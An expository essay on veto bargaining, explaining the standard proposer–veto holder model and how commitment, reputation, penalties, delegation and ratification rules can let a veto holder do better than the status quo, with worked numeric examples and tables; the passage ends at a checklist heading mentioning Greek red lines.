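# How a veto holder can get more than the status quo: commitment, reputation and delegation

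## What a veto is worth before any tactic is used

In veto bargaining, one party (the proposer) writes a proposal, and another (the veto holder) can only accept or reject it. The status quo is whatever happens after a rejection. A president who receives a bill from a legislature is a veto holder. So are voters with a school budget on the ballot, a parliament with a treaty that it may not amend, and a manager whose subordinate brings a single plan. *Models of Vetoes and Veto Bargaining* (Cameron and McCarty, 2004), a review of the field, gives these examples and several more. A person who approves or rejects code that an AI system has drafted is also a veto holder.

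The standard model of this situation began with local referenda on public spending. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, imagined officials who want the largest budget they can get and who put one figure to the voters. If the voters reject it, they get a fallback budget already set by law. Nobody else can put a rival figure on the ballot, so the voters cannot hold out for the median voter's preferred budget. Political scientists later applied the reasoning to presidents and Congress, where a single person accepts or rejects the proposal, and that version is easier to learn.

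### The model

We can represent the possible outcomes as points on a line, for instance budgets from small to large. The veto holder's ideal point, the outcome it likes best, is p, and the proposer's is c. Each party loses more the further an outcome lies from its ideal point. In the simplest version, the loss equals the distance, so the veto holder's loss from an outcome x is |x − p| and the proposer's is |x − c|. The status quo is q.

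The proposer makes one proposal, b. If the veto holder accepts, the outcome is b, and if it rejects, the outcome is q. Both sides know all three points. (American presidents also face the possibility that Congress overrides them, which the simple version leaves out.)

We can solve the model by working backwards from the veto holder's decision. Suppose q lies below p and p lies below c, so that both sides want to move up from the status quo but the proposer wants to go further. The veto holder accepts b if b is no further from p than q is. Since q lies p − q below p, the highest acceptable proposal is p + (p − q), or 2p − q, and the veto holder will accept anything from q to that point. The proposer anticipates this and picks the point in that range closest to its own ideal, which is the smaller of c and 2p − q.

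The examples for every tactic use the same numbers: q = 0, p = 0.4 and c = 1. The veto holder accepts anything from 0 to 0.8, and the proposer, who would like 1, offers 0.8. The veto holder loses 0.4 whether it accepts or rejects, and the model assumes that it accepts when indifferent. In *Veto Games* (Miller 2000), an expository paper on the same model, the proposer instead stops just short of the limit. Miller remarks that the difficulty in practice is that the proposer does not know exactly where the limit is.

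The proposer gets all the gains from agreement. Under the status quo, the veto holder loses 0.4 and the proposer loses 1, for a combined loss of 1.4. An agreement at 0.8 reduces their combined loss by 0.8, to 0.6. The veto holder still loses 0.4, while the proposer's loss falls to 0.2.

Yet the proposer would also have preferred 0.4, the veto holder's ideal point, to the status quo, since it would lose 0.6 there instead of 1. A tactic could therefore move the outcome from 0.8 to as low as 0.4. Within that range the two sides' losses always add up to 0.6, so any reduction in the veto holder's loss increases the proposer's by the same amount.

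### When a tactic has something to win

Some arrangements of the three points leave nothing to recover. If p and c coincide, the proposer offers exactly what the veto holder wants.

If the status quo lies between the two ideal points, the veto holder cannot get anything better than the status quo. Suppose p is still 0.4 and c is still 1, but q is now 0.6. The veto holder wants a lower outcome and would accept anything from 0.2 to 0.6. The proposer wants a higher one and likes nothing in that range better than 0.6, so it proposes nothing. The veto keeps the outcome from rising to 1, but it cannot bring it down to 0.4, because the proposer can always keep 0.6 by making no proposal. Even the president Miller considers, who can bind himself irrevocably before Congress acts, gains nothing in this case.

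When the proposer's ideal point is already acceptable to the veto holder, the plain veto is worthless, but a commitment can still help. With q back at 0 and c at 0.6, the proposer asks for 0.6 and gets it, just as it would if there were no veto, because the veto holder loses 0.2 by accepting and 0.4 by rejecting. But the proposer loses 0.6 under the status quo and only 0.2 at an outcome of 0.4, so it would rather concede 0.4 than keep the status quo. A veto holder that really could bind itself to reject anything higher would therefore get 0.4. Miller's analysis gives the same answer.

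The same holds when the veto holder wants to go further than the proposer. With q = 0, c = 0.5 and p = 0.7, the proposer offers 0.5, and the veto holder accepts because rejection would leave it with 0. Kiewiet and McCubbins based their study of federal budgets, *Presidential Influence on Congressional Appropriations Decisions*, on this asymmetry. They argued that a president who wants to spend less than Congress can use the veto to hold spending down, but one who wants to spend more cannot use it to raise spending, because the fallback is usually a stopgap budget that he likes even less than the bill.

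Kiewiet and McCubbins compared presidential requests with final appropriations for 43 federal agencies over the fiscal years 1948 to 1979. When the president seemed to want no more spending than Congress did, a request 1% higher went with an appropriation about 1% higher. When he seemed to want more, it went with an appropriation about 0.46% higher. The second figure would have been zero if the veto were the president's only influence, but presidents have other means of persuasion, so the gap between the two figures is better evidence about the veto than either figure alone. Presidents vetoed 18 appropriations bills in those years, and on Kiewiet and McCubbins's reading, they never did so because a bill spent too little.

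Miller's free-spending president, by contrast, can get Congress to appropriate more than it wants to. The two analyses are compatible because only Miller assumes that the president can commit himself in advance. In Kiewiet and McCubbins's analysis he cannot, because Congress knows that he will prefer the bill to the stopgap at the end of the fiscal year.

### How a worse status quo weakens the veto

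Because q enters the formula 2p − q with a minus sign, moving the status quo further from the veto holder's ideal point moves the proposal the same distance further away on the other side. With p held at 0.4 and c at 1, the proposal varies only with q.

| Status quo (q) | Highest acceptable proposal (2p − q) | What the proposer offers | Veto holder's loss | Loss that the veto prevents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
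| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| −0.3 | 1.1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |

The last column compares the offer with an outcome of 1, which the proposer would impose if nobody could veto it. In the running example, the veto is worth 0.2. Once the status quo falls to −0.2, the veto is worth nothing, because the veto holder would rather accept the proposer's ideal point than keep the status quo.

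Romer and Rosenthal illustrated this with a highway department that wants to replace an old bridge and must demolish it to build the new one. The worse the old bridge, the more the department can get voters to approve for its replacement, although under ordinary cost-benefit analysis the best size for the new bridge would not depend on the state of the old one. Romer and Rosenthal also used the model to question "zero-base" budgeting, a reform then before Congress that would have made agencies periodically justify their budgets from zero. If a majority would never let a programme lapse, a fallback of zero strengthens the agency's threat, so a reform meant to cut spending could raise it.

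Oregon law let each school district raise a certain sum without asking the voters, based on the district's finances in 1916 plus 6% a year. In many districts this sum was zero, so if voters rejected the budget, the schools had no local money to operate. *Political Markets, Property Tax Referenda, and Local School Spending* analyzed districts that held referenda between 1981 and 1986 and concluded that large districts used inadequate fallback budgets, and the implied threat of closing schools, to get more spending than voters wanted.

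The rules then changed, and from 1987 to 1990 the fallback was at least the previous year's spending in dollars. In *The twilight of the setter*, Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found that this "safety net" sharply limited the officials' ability to win large budgets by threat. Two of the three had originally proposed the theory, so they had a stake in the result, but a change of rules is still a better test than a comparison between districts that may differ in many other ways.

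A veto holder with any say over the fallback should probably try to change it first. Raising the fallback q from 0 to 0.2 lowers the offer from 0.8 to 0.6 without any threat.

### Vetoes that nobody uses

In none of the cases so far does the veto holder reject a proposal. A proposer who knows the other side's limit either stays within it or proposes nothing, because a proposal that will be vetoed gains nothing. In the running example, the veto lowers the offer from 1 to 0.8, but an observer who saw only that offer and its acceptance might conclude that the veto was a formality. Miller attributes the effect of an unused veto to "anticipated reactions", and Cameron, in *The Presidential Veto*, writes of the "silent tempering" of legislation.

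Cameron and McCarty conclude that we can learn nothing about the extent of veto power from how often vetoes occur. When the proposer's ideal point was 0.6, the veto holder also accepted everything, and the veto had changed nothing. A record of 100% approval is therefore consistent both with a veto that changed the proposals and with one that had no effect. To tell which, one has to know what the proposer would have offered to someone with no power to refuse. Cameron points out that there is no such comparison for American presidents, because every one of them has had the veto.

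By Cameron's count, presidents vetoed about 2% of all enactments between 1945 and 1992, and as many as 20% of the very important ones when the other party controlled Congress. The model as it stands predicts no vetoes. Cameron and Gibson (2020), in *New Directions in Veto Bargaining*, compare the puzzle to strikes, trials and wars. If both sides knew exactly how such a conflict would end, they could agree on that outcome beforehand and avoid the losses. A veto therefore requires incomplete information as well as disagreement. Typically, the proposer is unsure what type of veto holder it faces.

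Without that uncertainty, holding out for a better offer does not help the veto holder either, even if the proposer can make another offer after a rejection. Cameron and McCarty sketch a proof by Primo that the offers stay the same. In the last round, the proposer offers 0.8 as before because nothing follows. In the round before that, the veto holder can accept 0.8 and lose 0.4 in each of the two rounds, or it can reject the offer, lose 0.4 under the status quo, and lose 0.4 again when it accepts 0.8 in the next round. The proposer knows that the veto holder gains nothing by holding out, so it has no reason to improve the offer. The same reasoning applies to any number of earlier rounds, and Primo extends it to bargaining without end.

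Perhaps we should not take the 0.8 entirely literally. Many experiments have studied the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and both get nothing if the other refuses. Proposers tend to offer more than the theory predicts, and responders sometimes reject low offers that they should, in theory, accept. Cameron and McCarty warn that the ultimatum game matches the veto model only loosely, and in 2004 they knew of little or no experimental work on vetoes themselves. Still, a little spite is enough to make a veto holder reject an offer that leaves them exactly indifferent, so a cautious proposer might offer somewhat more.

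Guenther and Kernell, in *Veto Threat Bargaining with a Bicameral Congress*, object that the standard model has Congress making barely acceptable take-it-or-leave-it offers and presidents who cannot issue credible threats. The second objection matters more for a veto holder who wants to do better than 0.8. In the example, the proposer has no reason to believe the threat "I will reject anything above 0.4," because the veto holder would lose 0.3 by accepting an offer of 0.7 and 0.4 by rejecting it.

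The veto holder can change that in three ways. It can publicly commit to an acceptance threshold, with a penalty for backing down that would leave it worse off accepting a proposal that misses the threshold than rejecting it. *Circumventing Formal Structure through Commitment* (Ingberman and Yao, 1991) showed that a president able to make "clear-cut" commitments can counter the advantage Congress gets from writing the bill. The veto holder can also build a reputation by rejecting proposals it would otherwise have accepted, until the proposer believes its limit is stricter than it is. Or it can hand the veto to a delegate whose ideal point is closer to the status quo, and who would reject 0.7 without bluffing.

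## Choosing an acceptance threshold

A veto holder that wants to bind itself has to decide where to set its acceptance threshold and how to word it. Ingberman and Yao (1991) modelled how the threshold and the penalty for crossing it work together. Cameron, Lapinski and Riemann restate the model for a president and Congress in *Testing Formal Theories of Political Rhetoric* (2000). The model adds one move to the start of the standard game.

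The president first announces a set of acceptable bills and pledges to veto every bill outside it. Congress then writes one bill, knowing the pledge, and the president signs or vetoes it. If he signs a bill outside the set, he incurs a penalty for backing down, in addition to any loss from the bill itself. Both sides know the size of the penalty in advance. The model assumes this penalty exists and does not cover how a veto holder might create one.

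The announced set could have an upper and a lower end, but Miller points out that only the end between the two ideal points matters. In the running example (q = 0, p = 0.4, c = 1), the proposer wants more than the veto holder, so the veto holder only needs to pledge to reject anything above some threshold a.

### How low a fixed penalty can hold the line

Suppose the proposer ignores the pledge and offers some b above a. If the veto holder accepts, it loses b − p from the outcome and k from backing down. If it rejects, it loses p − q. It therefore accepts any breach up to the point where b − p + k equals p − q, which is b = 2p − q − k. For the pledge to hold, the threshold must be no lower than that point. The lowest threshold that a penalty of k can hold is

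a = 2p − q − k.

With no penalty, the lowest threshold the veto holder can hold is the old limit of 2p − q, or 0.8. A penalty of 0.1 lowers it to 0.7, and a penalty of 0.4 lowers it to 0.4, the veto holder's ideal point. The veto holder has no reason to go lower, because the proposer would offer exactly the threshold, and the veto holder likes 0.3 less than 0.4. A penalty larger than p − q therefore gets the veto holder no better offer, although it gives some margin for error. The proposer complies with the threshold in each case, so nobody incurs the penalty.

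A veto holder that demands more than its penalty for backing down makes credible may gain nothing from its pledge. Suppose k is 0.1 and the veto holder pledges to reject anything above 0.5, but the proposer offers 0.7 anyway. The veto holder accepts, losing 0.3 from the outcome and 0.1 from backing down. Its total loss of 0.4 is the same as without a pledge. If it had pledged to reject only offers above 0.7, it would have lost 0.3.

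The size of the error hardly matters. A threshold of 0.69 fails in the same way as 0.5 and leaves the veto holder 0.1 worse off, whereas 0.71 leaves it only 0.01 worse off. A veto holder that is unsure how much backing down would hurt should therefore choose the looser threshold.

Small penalties can also have no effect. If the proposer's ideal point is 0.6, it never wanted 0.7, and the penalty must exceed 0.2 before the offer changes.

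Pushing a proposer further than it wants to go requires an even larger penalty. With q = 0, c = 0.5 and p = 0.7, the veto holder would like to reject anything below 0.7. Accepting the proposer's favourite, 0.5, leaves policy only 0.2 from the veto holder's ideal point, while rejecting it leaves policy 0.7 away. The veto holder therefore needs a penalty of at least 0.5 to refuse that offer and 0.7 to hold out for its own ideal point. Miller's free-spending president avoids this problem because the commitment is irrevocable, but a president bound only by a penalty would need a large one.

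### Why a growing penalty gains nothing

Ingberman and Yao call a commitment "clear-cut" if every breach carries the same penalty and "diffuse" if the penalty starts at zero and grows with the size of the breach. At least when nobody can override the veto, a diffuse commitment works less well than a clear-cut one, however steeply the penalty rises.

The veto holder is better off accepting a proposal at the threshold than rejecting it. A proposal just beyond the threshold brings only a tiny penalty, so the veto holder accepts that too. The proposer can push further until the outcome and the penalty together leave the veto holder no better off than the status quo would. The table shows the results for two penalties, one equal to the excess over the threshold and one three times as large.

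| Penalty | Announced threshold | What the proposer offers | Penalty paid | Veto holder's total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 0.8 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Fixed, 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Fixed, 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Fixed, 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Equal to the excess | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Three times the excess | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

The steeper penalty brings the outcome closer to 0.4, but the penalty the veto holder bears offsets the whole improvement. Cameron and colleagues likewise conclude that a president who cannot be overridden would do better with a clear-cut commitment and so would not make a diffuse one. An organisation might still want its negotiator to make a diffuse commitment if the negotiator alone bears the penalty and the organisation cares only about the outcome, because it would then prefer 0.5 to 0.8.

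The answer changes when a supermajority can override the veto. Suppose it would override a veto of any bill up to 0.6, and the president has pledged to reject anything above 0.4, with a penalty equal to the excess. Congress knows that he would veto anything above 0.6 and that the veto would stand, so it passes 0.6. He vetoes the bill, Congress overrides him, and he loses 0.2 instead of the 0.4 he would have lost without a pledge. He incurs no penalty because he kept his word. A fixed penalty of 0.2 and a threshold of 0.6 would have produced the same outcome, so the growing penalty is no longer worse than a fixed one.

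Whether a commitment is clear-cut or diffuse depends on the penalty for breaking it, not on how precisely it is worded. Wikisum's *Ingberman and Yao*, an unsigned set of student notes, gives "no new taxes" as an example of a clear-cut commitment and "no taxes more than 3.2%" as an example of a diffuse one. But the 3.2% limit is clear-cut if a tax of 3.3% brings the same disgrace as a tax of 10%. Cameron and colleagues tried to sort presidents' veto threats into the two kinds by their wording, but their coders could not agree reliably. Before announcing a limit, a veto holder should probably ask what penalty it would face for a very small breach, because the commitment is diffuse if that penalty is small.

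### When the proposer might walk away

So far the proposer has accepted any threshold that leaves it better off than the status quo. A real proposer may have other uses for its time, or may have made a pledge of its own. Suppose it walks away if the threshold is below some minimum. The veto holder does not know this minimum and thinks it is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8. Suppose also that the veto holder's penalty is large enough to make it keep to whatever threshold it picks.

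The chance that the proposer can live with a threshold of a is (a − 0.2)/0.6. If it complies, the veto holder loses a − 0.4 instead of 0.4, a gain of 0.8 − a. The expected gain over the status quo is the product of the two:

(0.8 − a)(a − 0.2)/0.6.

This is zero at 0.2 and at 0.8, and it peaks halfway between them, at 0.5. (The formula applies only from 0.4 upwards. Below that, a lower threshold reduces both the chance of agreement and the value of agreeing.)

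| Threshold | Chance of agreement | Gain if they agree | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1/3 | 0.4 | 0.133 |
| 0.5 | 1/2 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| 0.6 | 2/3 | 0.2 | 0.133 |
| 0.7 | 5/6 | 0.1 | 0.083 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The best threshold is therefore 0.5, with an expected gain of 0.15 and a breakdown half the time. Every breakdown wastes a deal that both sides would have preferred to the status quo. For example, a proposer with a minimum of 0.6 would have settled for 0.65, and the veto holder would have been better off too. But holding to 0.5 requires a penalty of 0.3, which makes accepting 0.65 worse for the veto holder than the status quo.

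The veto holder does not need a very accurate guess. A threshold that is off by 0.1 in either direction reduces the expected gain only from 0.15 to 0.133. A veto holder who is especially worried about a breakdown might reasonably choose 0.6, or even 0.7, where talks fail only one time in six.

If all minimums in the range are equally likely, the best threshold is halfway between the lowest possible minimum and 2p − q, unless that midpoint is below p. The top of the range usually makes no difference. If the minimum lay between 0.2 and 0.6, the best threshold would still be 0.5, though the proposer would accept it three times out of four. The best threshold is looser when the status quo is worse. If q falls to −0.1, it rises to 0.55.

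*Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (2020) studies the reverse case, in which the proposer does not know what the veto holder will accept and can offer a menu of options instead of a single one. When the risk of a veto is serious enough, the proposer's best menu can include the veto holder's ideal point, which the veto holder then picks. A veto holder in that position should keep quiet, because announcing a limit of 0.7 would only reveal that it would accept 0.7.

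### Approving larger requests some of the time

A threshold can have a graduated chance of veto as well as a graduated penalty. *The optimality of (stochastic) veto delegation* (2022) studies a policy maker who commits to approve proposals up to one limit, veto with rising probability above it, and veto everything beyond a second limit. In its simplest example, a heavily biased adviser knows more than the policy maker and can propose either of two new policies. The policy maker always approves the first but approves the second, which the adviser would otherwise favour, only half the time. This leaves the adviser indifferent between them, so it has no reason to push the second when the first is more suitable.

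The scheme is useful because the adviser knows which policy suits the circumstances. It can backfire when the only unknown is how little the proposer will settle for. In the earlier example with an unknown minimum, suppose the veto holder always approves 0.5 and approves 0.65 half the time. Some proposers who would have walked away from 0.5 now try for 0.65. But if a proposer's gain is how far the approved policy is above its minimum, so do proposers with minimums between 0.35 and 0.5, who would have settled for 0.5. The veto holder's expected gain falls from 0.15 to about 0.11.

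### What the threshold leaves out

Real proposals differ in more than one respect, and a pledge about one of them leaves the proposer free to make up its losses on the others. Suppose the veto holder has pledged to reject any price above 0.5, with a penalty of 0.3 for breaking the pledge, and has said nothing about quality. At a price of 0.5 it loses 0.1, compared with 0.4 under the status quo. The proposer can therefore lower the quality until the veto holder loses another 0.3. The veto holder will still accept, and it incurs no penalty because the price is within the limit.

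The veto holder is now back to a total loss of 0.4. In general, if it sets the lowest threshold its penalty can enforce, the room left for losses elsewhere is exactly k, the same amount it had gained from the pledge. Cameron and McCarty note that most predictions of the simpler veto models still hold with more than one dimension, so we should expect a proposer to use this room if it benefits.

That last condition helps the veto holder decide what to put in the pledge. The pledge should cover features where the veto holder's loss would be the proposer's gain. If the proposer gains nothing by lowering quality, the pledge need not mention it. *The Cherry-Picking Trap* (Ali, Mihm and Siga, 2026) gives the example of a supplier whose redesign cuts costs but may compromise quality. A buyer who pledged only to reject redesigns that save less than 10% would invite the supplier to save money at the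 expense of quality.

One remedy is to state several limits. Each limit closes a gap but also gives the proposer another reason to walk away. If the proposer can meet each of two unrelated limits half the time, it can meet both only a quarter of the time. Each limit may therefore have to be looser than it would be alone.

Another option is a single broad limit, such as "nothing that leaves us worse off than last year's contract". This covers price, quality and anything else the proposer might change. But people can argue about whether a given contract breaches it, and a veto holder that can argue there was no breach may avoid the penalty. A measurable limit is easier to enforce, but the proposer can more easily get around it by shifting the loss to something it doesn't cover. Perhaps the best compromise is one measurable limit on the main item, plus one or two on the items where the proposer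 could most easily shift the loss.

When a veto holder can only accept or reject a whole proposal, proposers can also attach unwelcome items to something that both sides want and the veto holder badly needs. Fox and Polborn (2022) begin with an example from September 2013, when Republicans in Congress threatened not to raise the federal debt ceiling unless the increase came with entitlement reform. A veto holder could pledge to reject any proposal that combines unrelated items, or ask for the right to strike out individual items. Fox and Polborn warn that an item-by-item veto also blocks useful trades. If each side dislikes one half of a package but both like the whole, the package passes only if nobody can split it.

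Some losses are hard to limit because the veto holder cannot see them. In an example from Ali and colleagues, the proposer chooses from eight viable policies, and the veto holder can evaluate the chosen one only a quarter of the time. The proposer picks a policy that benefits both sides in about 84% of cases. Yet a veto holder who cannot evaluate the proposal approves it only about 17% of the time, because it might not benefit both sides. The veto holder's expected gain is 0.1 and the proposer's is 0.58.

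If the responder instead pledged to reject everything it could not evaluate, and kept to this, the proposer would have no reason to offer a harmful policy, since it could never pass. Ali and colleagues calculate that the responder would gain 0.53 on average if the proposer were limited to mutually beneficial policies and all of them passed. Under the pledge, only a quarter would pass, so the responder's expected gain would be about 0.13, slightly more than 0.1. If the responder could evaluate half of the proposals, the same pledge would yield about 0.27, so learning to evaluate proposals is worth more than the pledge itself.

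The veto holder also has a reason not to demand too much on the visible items. Ali and colleagues find that a veto holder who can commit may do best to approve some policies that are not its favourites, to make cherry-picking less tempting. A proposer that can do reasonably well within the limits has less to gain from hiding a loss outside them.

### When to build in exceptions

A threshold that was credible when announced may stop being credible if the status quo gets worse. With a threshold of 0.5 and a penalty of 0.3, for example, a drop in q from 0 to −0.3 before the proposer drafts an offer raises the veto holder's loss from rejection to 0.7. By the formula, a penalty of 0.3 can now sustain only thresholds of 0.8 or higher, so the proposer offers 0.8 and the veto holder accepts, despite its announced threshold. It loses 0.4 from the outcome and 0.3 from the penalty, the same total as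 if it had rejected the offer.

An exception that suspended the pledge in an emergency would help only a little. With no limit in force, the proposer would ask for its ideal point of 1, and the veto holder would accept and lose 0.6. The veto holder would do much better with an exception that raised the limit to 0.8. The penalty is large enough to enforce that limit even in the emergency, so the proposer would offer 0.8, and the veto holder would keep its pledge and lose only 0.4. An exception should therefore replace the threshold with a looser one, and the veto holder should announce both at the start. If it announces the looser one only after the emergency has begun, the change will look like backing down.

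Exceptions for small overruns are less useful. If everyone knows that the veto holder will tolerate an excess of 0.05 over a limit of 0.5, the proposer will offer 0.55 every time.

The veto holder should also avoid exceptions that the proposer can trigger. In the example, the emergency raises the offer from 0.5 to 0.8, so a proposer that could cause one, perhaps by delaying its draft until existing funds ran out, would have good reason to do so. It is safer to tie the exception to an event that the proposer does not control and an outsider can confirm, such as a flood or a court ruling.

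## Making the threshold binding

The threshold formula takes the penalty for backing down as given, but a real veto holder has to create that penalty, and the proposer has to believe in it. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, argued that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself", and asked how people manage to bind themselves. He reprinted the essay in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), which Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, credits with turning game theorists' attention to commitment.

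### The house buyer's bet

Schelling imagines a buyer for whom a house is worth $20,000 and who wants to pay only $16,000. If the seller knows this, simply insisting on $16,000 will not work. The buyer instead makes an enforceable bet with a third party: if he pays more than $16,000 for the house, he forfeits $5,000. He then shows the seller the contract. A price of $17,000 would now cost him $22,000 in all, which is more than the house is worth to him, so the seller can have $16,000 or no sale. (An angry seller might still refuse out of spite.)

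The buyer must stand to forfeit at least $4,000 to hold the price at $16,000. If he staked only $3,000, the seller could charge $17,000, because the buyer would then pay $20,000 in total, including the forfeit, and be no worse off than if he lost the house.

The buyer could also make the house less valuable to himself. If he likes it because it is near his business, he could move the business, and the seller would see that he no longer had any reason to pay more than $16,000. But the house would then be worth only $16,000 to him, so he would gain nothing by buying it at that price. The bet is better because it costs him nothing as long as he pays no more than $16,000.

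Schelling also explains how the seller can defeat the bet. The seller offers the third party, say, $100 to cancel it, and threatens to sell the house for $16,000 otherwise. The third party gets nothing from a sale at $16,000, so even $100 is worth taking. Once the bet is off, the buyer will again pay up to $20,000. The third party might hold out for more than $100, since the release is worth up to $4,000 to the seller, but that only changes how the seller and the third party split the money the buyer had hoped to save.

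The weakness is that whoever is owed the forfeit can bargain over it. Making it payable to the seller would be worse still, because the seller could waive it and ask for $20,000. Schelling suggests betting with many people, so that reaching them all would cost the seller too much. In a footnote about a similar contract, he imagines firms that specialise in holding such claims and whose business depends on a reputation for never renegotiating.

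A contract also gives little commitment power if a party can usually find a valid legal reason to renege on it, as Tatur points out in *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments*. A proposer that expects the veto holder to find such a reason will ignore the bond, however large.

### Pledges before an audience

The penalty can also be a loss of standing. Schelling describes a union that wants $2 and expects the management to offer $1.60. Its officials persuade the members that the management can afford $2, and perhaps that any negotiator who gets much less is incompetent. The officials would then risk their positions by accepting $1.60, and the management can see this. Governments seem to do something similar before international talks, when they make public statements that turn public opinion against any concession.

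No single person can sell the veto holder a release from this penalty, as the bettor could, but the audience may choose not to impose it. Park (2019), in *Domestic Politics and International Bargaining*, questions the usual assumption that citizens always punish a leader who breaks a public commitment. Ashworth and Ramsay (2019), in *Optimal Domestic Constraints in International Crises*, find that whether citizens should punish a leader for backing down rather than going to war depends on the status quo and the costs of war. Similarly, if a strike would hurt union members more than a settlement at $1.60, they have good reason to forgive the officials who accept that settlement. An audience that shares the veto holder's interests is therefore probably a poor choice, because it will be tempted to forgive a concession just when the veto holder is tempted to make one.

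The audience also has to see both the pledge and the outcome. A proposer can insist on secret talks, or change the form of the offer so that nobody can compare it with the pledge. In Schelling's example, management replaces part of the wage with fringe benefits that have no clear wage equivalent. The proposer can also give the veto holder an excuse, for instance by arguing that a word such as "productivity" is ambiguous and that the pledge allows the deal after all.

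A pledge is easier to defend if it rests on a principle. Schelling doubted that anyone could commit firmly to $2.07½, since there is no obvious reason not to settle for $2.02¼. But a negotiator might commit to a cost-of-living increase that happens to come to $2.07½. The audience can still calculate whether the deal falls short, and the negotiator has a reason to insist on that figure rather than a nearby one.

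*Prenegotiation Public Commitment in Domestic and International Bargaining* (Leventoğlu and Tarar, 2005) presents a formal model of negotiators who make public commitments before talks begin. In the model, a commitment gives a negotiator leverage if backing down would damage them politically at home. But if both negotiators would suffer similar damage, they end up in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by making a high public demand whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if neither did.

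For example, suppose two negotiators would split 100 equally if neither made a pledge. If only one pledges to get 60, the split is 60 to 40. If both pledge to get 60, they again split the 100 equally, but each loses 5 for falling short and ends up with 45. Pledging therefore gets a negotiator 60 rather than 50 if the opponent hasn't pledged, and 45 rather than 40 if the opponent has. So both pledge and get 45 each, although they would have got 50 each if neither had pledged.

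*Public commitment in crisis bargaining* concludes that war becomes possible when both sides use public commitments for leverage, even if neither is uncertain about the other. This risk gives negotiators a reason to meet in secret, but secrecy also removes the veto holder's penalty for backing down.

It also matters who commits first. In one of Schelling's examples, two people bargain by mail, and a letter binds its writer once signed. If each signs before receiving the other's letter, they may be stuck with incompatible demands. A proposer that has already bound itself will not respond to a veto holder's pledge, however firm. Congress can commit before the president does by attaching a rider to a bill at the end of a session, when the president can only sign the bill or lose it.

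### Legal limits and ratification

A veto holder can avoid the need for a penalty if it has no power to accept a bad offer. Schelling's example is an American government that negotiates under a law limiting what it may concede. If Congress clearly will not reconvene in time to change the law, foreign governments know that pressing the negotiators is pointless. (A board can restrict its purchasing agent in the same way, though an agent with fixed instructions raises questions of its own.)

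The proposer can read the law for itself, and the negotiators cannot waive it, but whoever imposed the limit can lift it. The proposer may therefore try to delay until Congress meets, or press for a special session. A three-month limit gives the veto holder little protection if the proposer can comfortably wait four months.

A veto holder can also make acceptance depend on a vote by a larger group. In international relations, the idea that a negotiator gains from such constraints is known as the Schelling conjecture. Humphreys, in *Strategic Ratification*, traces its development through Robert Putnam, who called the agreements that a domestic constituency prefers to the status quo its "winset" and argued that a smaller winset helps the negotiator. Humphreys notes that although a smaller winset excludes bad agreements, it may exclude good ones too.

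Haller and Holden (1997), in *Ratification Requirement and Bargaining Power*, study a group that bargains through an agent and must then ratify the result. They show that requiring more than a simple majority can win the group a larger share of the gains, but that a minority may then block an agreement that would benefit the group. Sethi and Yoo, in *Group bargaining*, also find that a group's total share rises with the majority it requires. In their model, the group's size does not affect that total, and a higher requirement spreads the gains more equally among its members.

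We can see both effects by replacing the veto holder in the running example with a committee of five. The members' ideal points are 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, and the status quo is still 0. Each member accepts anything up to twice their ideal point, so their limits are 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1 and 1.2. The proposer, whose ideal point is 1, proposes the policy closest to 1 that will still get the votes it needs.

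| Votes needed | Highest proposal that passes | Middle member's loss |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 4 of 5 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 5 of 5 | 0.4 | 0 |

Requiring a fourth vote helps the middle member as much as a penalty of 0.2, without anyone having to make a threat. But if the proposer would walk away from anything below 0.5, the unanimity rule prevents agreement, even though four of the five members prefer 0.5 to the status quo and would pass it if only four votes were required.

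The rule protects the committee only if it is as hard to repeal as to satisfy. Suppose the committee needs four votes to accept a proposal but only three to change its rules, and the proposer offers 0.7. Three members prefer 0.7 to the status quo, so they can vote to drop the four-vote requirement and then accept the offer. A proposer that foresees this will bargain as if it needed only three votes.

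A referendum requirement has the same weakness if an ordinary majority in parliament can repeal it. But while it is in force, a proposer would find it hard to buy off a whole electorate, and voters cannot quietly agree to waive the vote. Redesigning the agreement so that it does not require a referendum might be easier. A government that wants the requirement to strengthen its bargaining position should therefore apply it to a broad class of decisions and make the law difficult to amend.

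Ratification does not always help, even when the rule is secure. Most of the earlier models that Humphreys reviews treat every offer to the ratifier as final, so the ratifier matters only if it prefers the status quo to what the negotiators would have agreed without it. Humphreys finds that a ratification requirement can help even when the ratifier prefers every possible deal to the status quo, because the ratifier can reject one deal if it expects a better one. But the negotiators in this model take turns making offers, so a committee that only receives proposals from the other side cannot count on the same benefit.

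The evidence from real negotiations is also weaker than the theory might suggest. Hug and König (2002) note that a well-known collection of case studies found hardly any general support for the simple version of Putnam's hypothesis. König and Slapin (2004) contrast Britain, where a simple majority in one chamber could approve further European integration, with Germany, where two-thirds majorities in both chambers had to agree. Under the theory, German negotiators should have had more leverage. But König and Slapin report an earlier finding that a hawkish legislature stops helping its government once their preferences are too far apart, because the outcome then reflects what the legislature wants rather than what the government wants.

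### A checklist, and the Greek red lines

Before relying on any of these devices, a veto holder should check four things:

- The proposer knows about the commitment before it drafts its proposal or binds itself to one.
- Reversing the commitment would cost the veto holder more than it would gain by accepting the proposal.
- Outsiders can tell whether the veto holder has kept its word.
- Nobody who could release the veto holder is both easy for the proposer to reach and cheap to persuade.

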